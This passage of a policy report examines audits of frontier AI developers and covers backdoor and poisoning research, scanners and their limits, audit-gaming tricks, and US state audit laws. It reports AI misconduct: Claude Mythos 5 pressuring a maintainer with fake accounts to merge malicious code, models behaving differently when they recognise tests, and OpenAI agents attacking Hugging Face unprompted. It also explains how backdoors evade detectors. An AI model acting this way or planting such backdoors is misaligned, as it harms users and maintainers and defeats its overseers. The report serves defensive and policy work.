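AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. The two upper levels need tools that did not exist when the recommendations were written, so the dates assume large investments. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They also typically get no training data, which puts them in a similar position to the team that failed in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

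RAND's levels rate a company's security, while the AALs rate the audit. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company barely meets SL1. A company that advertised an "AAL-3 audit" without giving the result would not be telling customers how secure it is.

### Which model did the auditor test?

An audit report is useful to a customer only if it covers the model the customer uses. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to specify the model version, safety settings and method of deployment. However, a version name doesn't reliably identify a model, because a company can change the files and keep the name.

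A hash can link an audit report to the exact model that was tested. The auditor can make a manifest of the model's files, include the manifest's hash in the report and sign the report digitally. Anyone with the files can then check whether they are the ones the report covers. The report won't cover a quantized copy, for which the auditor's findings may not hold.

Customers of a closed model have no files to hash, so the auditor has to make the comparison on the company's servers. At AAL-2, auditors would also develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the deployed model is the one they tested. Unlike cryptographic signatures, these provide statistical evidence that two models are the same, so they might miss a very small change.

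The hash of the weights does not cover the whole deployed system, which also includes filters, tools and a system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives the model). The auditor could also hash the files that contain these settings. EN 304 223 recommends that developers keep a log of changes to prompts and other settings, which would show an auditor what has changed since the last visit.

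#### When an update needs a new audit

Any update to a model's weights changes the hash, so the old audit report doesn't cover the updated model. Since the hash doesn't show how much the update matters, someone has to decide which changes are important enough for a new audit. The field has no agreed rule for this.

EN 304 223 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but it doesn't define "major". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* similarly call for independent assessments after "significant changes". A company that wants to avoid the expense of another assessment has an incentive to call its updates minor.

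Auditing every update in full is hardly practical. By Brundage and colleagues' figures, a company that updated its model monthly and paid for an AAL-1 audit each time would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. Each audit would also take weeks, so the company might release the next version before the report on the last one was ready.

ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. Its specification on continuous auditing replaces much of the manual work with automated measurements. The company first defines a measurement and a threshold for each requirement, and stakeholders approve this method. A program then measures the system repeatedly and reports any result that crosses a threshold. Stakeholders need to approve the method again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

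Automated monitoring would quickly catch an update that made known jailbreaks work again, if someone had thought to measure that. It would probably not catch a new kind of attack or a threshold that the company had set too low. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine automated monitoring of fast-changing settings with human reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and deeper reviews of management and security culture once or twice a year. If only a filter changes, the auditor could retest the deployed system and keep the earlier findings about the training data. New weights would at least require new tests of the model's behaviour, and the company's certificate would show a lower status until the auditor had done them.

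## What security audits find and what they miss

Auditors are good at finding weaknesses that someone has described before, such as an exposed password or a file format that can carry malware. They can look these up or test for them. A backdoor in a model is much harder to find, because only the attacker knows what triggers it and what the model will then do.

### Weaknesses that auditors find reliably

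Login credentials are easy to recognise and test. In 2023 the company Lasso Security searched public pages on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. It found 1,681 that still worked, giving access to accounts at 723 organisations. Some would have let a stranger change widely used models such as Meta's Llama 2. A routine search of this kind would probably have found the 14 credentials that OpenAI's agents discovered in a public dataset in July 2026.

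Unsafe file formats are also easy to spot. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as data, so opening a file can start an attacker's program. In 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed YOLOv7, a popular program for recognising objects in images, and found 11 vulnerabilities. Some allowed an attacker to run code on the user's machine, partly because YOLOv7 trusted model and settings files from outside. Trail of Bits also reviewed safetensors, a format meant to hold only data, and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

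An auditor finds vulnerable components by comparing a list of the developer's software with the public catalogue of flaws. The list has to include indirect dependencies, which made up most of the packages that the 48 projects examined by Cesarano and Monperrus depended on. Even with a complete list, the comparison reveals only flaws that someone has already reported, so it would not have exposed the unknown flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI's agents used.

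An auditor can test an incident plan by staging an alarm and watching who responds. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious network activity on 27 June but let the test run continue. Such a drill might have shown beforehand whether anyone knew when to stop a test run.

Safeguards against misuse often fail under testing too. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but if skilled testers can break almost any system, customers learn little from a pass or fail result. They would learn more from how long the attack took.

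### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without accessing the developer's computers, by publishing poisoned documents where the developer is likely to collect training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison.

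Researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

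Finding so few documents by sampling would be very hard. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), and the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them. An auditor who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones.

The experiment doesn't show that someone could backdoor a commercial model this way. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is more disruptive than dangerous, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made the model switch to German faded slowly as training on clean data continued.

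They also tried a more dangerous attack during fine-tuning, training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. Its agent behaves normally until the system date reaches 2026, and then also sends the user's credentials to an attacker. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the agent learned the backdoor. An auditor who examined this agent in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong unless they changed the system date.

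### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

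Call the honestly trained model h and the backdoored one h̃. Each gives one of two answers, +1 or −1. Using the secret key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which the backdoored model gives the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D is almost equally likely to raise an alarm for either model:

|Pr[D(h̃) = alarm] − Pr[D(h) = alarm]| is negligible

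"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only send queries, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), provided that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a check that changes the model's answer when an input contains a valid signature. A tester without the secret key can't produce such an input, for the same reason an impostor can't forge OpenAI's signature on a file. Someone who could read the model's internals might notice the added check.

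The proof covers only two simple kinds of model when the tester has the weights and the training data: models that use a technique called random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. To detect the tampering, the tester would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, are too hard for any computer.

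Today's language models are far more complicated than either kind, so the theorem doesn't show that an auditor with the weights must fail. It does mean that nobody can certify a classifier from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors through queries alone, however many they send. This is a strong argument for giving auditors deeper access.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. A developer could prove that it followed the training procedure and used random numbers supplied by someone else, though this would require much more computing. A user could add random noise to every input to drown out the attacker's small changes, but would need to know roughly how large those changes are. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

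### How well backdoor scanners work

Most attackers will presumably use simpler methods, which leave traces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three such traces. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. They react to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. They often react to just a fragment of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

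The scanner first gives the model the special markers that normally frame a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. It gives a high score to any phrase that captures most of the model's attention and makes its answers unusually uniform, and the auditor receives a ranked list of possible triggers.

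*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the response varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The scanner needs access to the model's files, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

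Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

#### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. From 2020, its evaluators built sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but works poorly on large models. The other searches for an input that triggers the backdoor, which worked better overall but takes much more computing.

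In a 2024 round on language models, the best programs from four teams perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four programs on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

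Not all detectors have this weakness, since those from an earlier round on question-answering models did almost as well on unreliable backdoors. But *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors did much worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more aggressively or more gently than usual. High detection rates may therefore apply only to backdoors like those in the test set.

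TrojAI also found that clean models can develop flaws that look like backdoors. A model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, for example, and a detector could mistake this shortcut for a trigger. The programme found no sure way to remove even a correctly detected backdoor without damaging the model. It did not test language models with more than about seven billion weights, so its results provide little evidence about the largest ones.

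#### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor has an advantage when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the auditor can compare the two. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions in which the weights changed, and translates these into a list of words. If someone had trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

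A word that revealed the backdoor was among the first ten listed in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to pick it out from the unrelated words in the lists.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from some audit methods. In tests, when the model was trained to act exactly like the original unless the trigger was present, methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity mostly failed, but comparing weights still worked. Rearranging the model's internal units defeated weight comparison but mostly not the other methods. No single method withstood both tricks, so an auditor would need at least two.

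As a control, they trained a clean model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as high in this harmless model, so an auditor still has to check whether a suspected trigger does anything. That can be difficult, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows with a model whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The paper's method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

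### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a model hub hosts one million models, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These numbers are hypothetical, but such a scanner would be better than most existing ones.

| | Malicious | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
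| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged models are malicious. The hub can't remove all 10,094 without angering thousands of honest publishers, and one person investigating one model a day would need about 40 years to check them all. The scan would also miss five malicious models, which would stay on the site.

A second scanner with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. About 90 malicious models and 100 clean ones would then fail both scans. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since both scanners could rely on the same shortcut, like the one with cows and grass.

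A single scanner's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half its alarms to be correct. Its maker would have to test it on roughly 30,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, compared with the 13 that Microsoft's scanner has correctly cleared.

The same scanner is far more useful on models that are already under suspicion. If investigators had 200 models from accounts linked to an attacker, and half were malicious, the scanner would catch 95 of the 100 malicious models and wrongly flag about one of the others. Auditors who examine a single model should also consider where it came from before they decide what an alarm means.

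### When the developer sees the test in advance

A dishonest developer that knows the auditor's questions can cheat without an undetectable backdoor. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked a type of audit that uses cryptography to keep the model secret in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. In this type of audit, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the model but prevents the developer from swapping it later. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model passes the test without revealing anything else about it.

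In many such schemes, the developer can see the test data before committing to a model. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that saves money by refusing claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It prepares its training data in three steps:

1. It takes every claim in the auditor's test data and labels it correctly.
2. Around each one, it adds slightly altered copies, all labelled "refuse".
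3. It trains a model on this data in the normal way.

The model gives the right answer for the auditor's claims and refuses nearly everything else. In experiments with a similar method, a model could score over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, since the certified model did get the test cases right and the company used that model afterwards. Even a proof that the company had trained the model correctly would not have exposed the trick, because the problem was in the training data.

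Common statistical checks did not help either, because the developer could add extra copies of the audit data until the training data looked similar enough to pass. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, some only if the auditor used public test data. Most of their experiments used decision trees, a simple type of model, but the attack also worked in early tests on neural networks.

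Their repair changes the order. The developer commits to a model first, and only then does the auditor draw fresh test data. How much data the auditor needs depends on the margin of error. Suppose the model should be wrong at most 5% of the time, and the auditor passes it if it is wrong on at most 7% of n = 10,000 fresh cases. This allows a margin of δ = 0.02. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 9% is then at most

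2e^(−2nδ²) = 2e^(−8) ≈ 0.0007

or less than one in a thousand. The auditor can't use the same cases again once the developer has seen them, so every audit needs new ones. The guarantee also concerns average behaviour on ordinary inputs. A backdoored model would pass if its trigger never appeared among the 10,000 cases.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently in a test even if its developer didn't intend it to. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no real-world harm.

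*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

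This makes test results hard to interpret. If a model attacks because it thinks no real people are involved, its developer can argue that it would behave better outside the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. The July incident supports their recommendation, since the maintainer was real. If a model behaves well after recognising a test, the auditor learns less about how it will behave for customers.

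Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.

Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, which come from examining the models' internal activity. In 43% of the company's automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

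### When the auditor fails

Auditors can miss problems because they have an incentive not to find them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, inspected some of the factories. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than those chosen by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

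The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The problem may be worse in AI, where only a few companies build frontier models and an auditor that upset one could lose a large share of its income. Having a second auditor rerun a random selection of the first auditor's tests would be a cheap safeguard.

An honest auditor can also miss a serious problem because it lies outside the audit's scope. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor compares how often a tool favours applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool could pass even if it leaked every applicant's personal data, because the law doesn't require auditors to check security.

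Many employers seem to have ignored the New York law or decided that it didn't apply to them. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in an employment decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is hiding one.

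The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. An AI security law could fail in the same way if developers decide for themselves whether it covers them and nobody checks.

### Why imperfect audits can still be worthwhile

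Companies may behave better when they expect an outsider to look. In Gujarat, factories whose auditors were more independent reduced their pollution.

Anthropic's review of its hacking evaluations is a smaller example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the transcripts containing the fourth incident while assembling material to share with METR. The company might have found them eventually, but it found them within weeks because it was preparing for an outside review.

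Audits also create records, which can become more useful over time. Souly and colleagues point out that a poisoner has to choose the documents first, while the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. If an audit requires the developer to keep its training data and the exact model files, investigators can scan both again when a better detector appears or someone discovers a trigger. If the developer had deleted the data, investigators could only retest the model.

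## Audit laws and bills in the United States

Illinois appears to be the only state that requires frontier AI developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York require the same companies to publish their safety plans, but don't require anyone outside the companies to check them. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said the state acted because Congress and the president were unwilling to pass a similar law.

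### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Only "large" frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could raise billions and train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and it would not need an audit. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its models.

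A qualifying company must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The state's emergency management agency must publish a list of companies that have filed. This should avoid one problem with New York City's audits of hiring tools, where outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

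### How the Illinois audit works

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did before the Gujarat experiment. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services.

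The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Since auditors of frontier AI have not yet agreed on any, two competent firms could carry out very different audits and both comply with the Act.

The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. It can protect its secrets by making the auditor read the materials on its premises, restricting notes and forbidding copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models themselves. An auditor could argue that it reasonably needs both, but the developer could dispute this.

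The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and advice on fixing them
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest
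- the lead auditor's signature, as Brundage and colleagues recommend

The report doesn't need to identify the model versions that the auditor examined or give hashes of their files, so a customer can't treat it as a certificate for a particular model.

#### What the public and officials can see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Where possible, it must say what kind of information it removed and why.

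The Attorney General and the emergency management agency get the redacted copy too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. This matters most for security, because a developer could justifiably remove a description of how an intruder might steal its weights. The officials who enforce the Act might then never learn of the auditor's most serious finding.

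California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a stronger rule. It would have let the state's Attorney General see the unredacted report on request, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislation-tracking site. Illinois does exempt unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a lawsuit. Developers must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward.

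#### Penalties

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making false statements about compliance, and breaking the developer's own safety framework. Only the Attorney General can sue.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2) to cost at least about that much. The fines alone are therefore a weak deterrent, though a company would probably also worry about the publicity. A bad audit report isn't an offence in itself, and the Act doesn't let the state block a model because of one.

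### What the auditor checks

DLA Piper's summary describes these as "third-party audits of AI models", but the Act doesn't require anyone to test a model. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10, which requires large developers to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model
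- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months
- avoid materially false statements about these matters

The duty to report serious incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including deciding which capabilities are dangerous, using outside assessors, and protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The Act sets no minimum level of protection for any of them, so much of the audit depends on what the developer has promised.

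Suppose two developers test their models' hacking abilities. One promises in its framework that an engineer will confirm before every test that the machines have no internet access. The auditor can ask for the engineer's records and report any that are missing. The other promises only to "take appropriate steps to contain tests". It might well pass its audit even if its machines were online for months, as the machines in Irregular's exercises were.

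Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring developers to publish their frameworks, so customers and researchers can compare them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The auditor could also criticise weak safeguards in its assessment of internal controls, even if the developer promised nothing specific.

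A framework can also lead to technical testing indirectly. If a developer promised in its framework to hire specialists every year to try to steal its model weights, the auditor would check that it had hired them. The auditor could also run its own test if it thought one necessary, but the Act doesn't require this.

### Which cyberattacks the Act covers

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evading its developer's or user's control, or engaging in certain harmful conduct, including cyberattacks, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

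An attack by a human hacker who uses AI as a tool therefore generally falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. If criminals directed a model to break into a hospital network and patients died, the criminals' involvement would probably count as human oversight. The same would apply to the Claude campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, since hackers were running it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so it is less clear whether the definition covers an attack in which a hacker picks a target and leaves the model to work alone for several days.

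The definition fits the Hugging Face break-in better, because nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack the site. The damage was far below $1 billion, but a framework has to address the risk that similar agents could cause much more.

Legislators may have left out human hackers because criminal law already applies to them and because many ordinary programs can also help them. The omission is still odd in a law on AI safety, since it lets a developer leave one of the best-documented harmful uses of AI out of its framework. If the developer includes safeguards against hackers, an auditor could check whether it follows them.

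The Act's rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer therefore doesn't have to tell the state about the theft of a frontier model if no one is killed or injured. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

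### California and New York: disclosure without audits

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but has no whistleblower protections, and neither measure requires an audit.

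An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists other bills that lost their audit requirements through amendments, including one on companion chatbots, which became law, and one on AI in health care, which was still pending. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any audit requirement for AI.

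That changed on 10 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These audits have little to do with cyberattacks.

Developers operate across the country, so they will probably treat the three states' laws as one national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues. Published audit reports from Illinois would then also be useful to Californians and New Yorkers. If a developer used one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor would in effect also check the developer's promises to California and New York.

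### Laws that create a profession of AI auditors

Illinois will require audits but has no system for licensing the auditors. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but frontier developers in the state don't have to hire any.

#### AB 1405: a register of auditors

Under AB 1405, California must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the main rules. Auditors must give clients a signed report and avoid financial or business ties that could affect their judgment. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer it for prosecution.

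An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Legislators weakened this rule, and the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward might still hesitate to upset it.

The register could also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the responsible agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small non-profit that specialises in testing models might not be able to. The final version may cost more or less.

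#### SB 813: independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a second category, the independent verification organisation, which is an auditor that the state recognises as an expert in assessing the risks of an AI system. This work could be much more technical than checking legal compliance. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify and when they should lose their status. Grounds for removal may include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity. An auditor's cybersecurity is important because its access to a developer's secrets makes it an attractive target for thieves.

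These organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. Each must send the state an annual report on its methods and any changes in its funding that could affect its independence.

California's SB 813 explicitly says that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, although WilmerHale describes the state as "imposing" an auditing framework. The bill does offer a modest incentive, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit of that system under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A company might therefore pay for an audit to show a court that it had been careful.

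The more ambitious July version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with the law and one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have expertise in everything from health care to cybersecurity. The final law has no commission. It requires the agency to draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

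#### Virginia and Connecticut

WilmerHale counts Virginia and Connecticut as the first two states with laws on independent verification. This seems to overstate Virginia's law, SB 384, which according to DLA Piper only directs officials to study whether such a system would be feasible and what effect it would have.

The first Illinois audits will therefore probably take place before any state has a working register of auditors. California's rules could still help, since an Illinois developer could choose an auditor that California had recognised. But Illinois doesn't require this, so a developer could also choose a firm that California had removed from its register.

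### A California bill to put evaluators inside AI companies

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, which would go much further than the Illinois law. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large frontier developers. It would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

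AB 1 defines a "large" developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which is exempt from the Illinois audit. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also reports that the bill would extend California's rules to more companies.

If the state assigned the evaluators, they would have much less incentive to please the developer. Evaluators who worked inside the company all year could also notice changes that an annual audit would miss. At OpenAI, for example, they might have seen the agents' message board in May if someone had shown them the logs. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things as the company does, so the state would probably need to rotate them.

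AB 1 also responds to the summer's incidents. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of them, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about them. The bill would expand the definition of a reportable incident to include such cases and give developers 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were in imminent danger. It would also let California's emergency services office issue orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

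AB 1 has only just entered the legislative process and could change substantially. It is one of more than a dozen AI bills introduced at the start of the session, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, both support new rules on AI, but that doesn't commit either of them to AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another package from the same day, including a temporary ban on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans.

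### Federal proposals

The federal government doesn't require audits of frontier developers. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give officials early access to their models. This could let officials test a model directly, which the Illinois Act doesn't require, but developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory system the same month in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The Center would review the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General. It could also suspend or revoke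 an organisation's licence.

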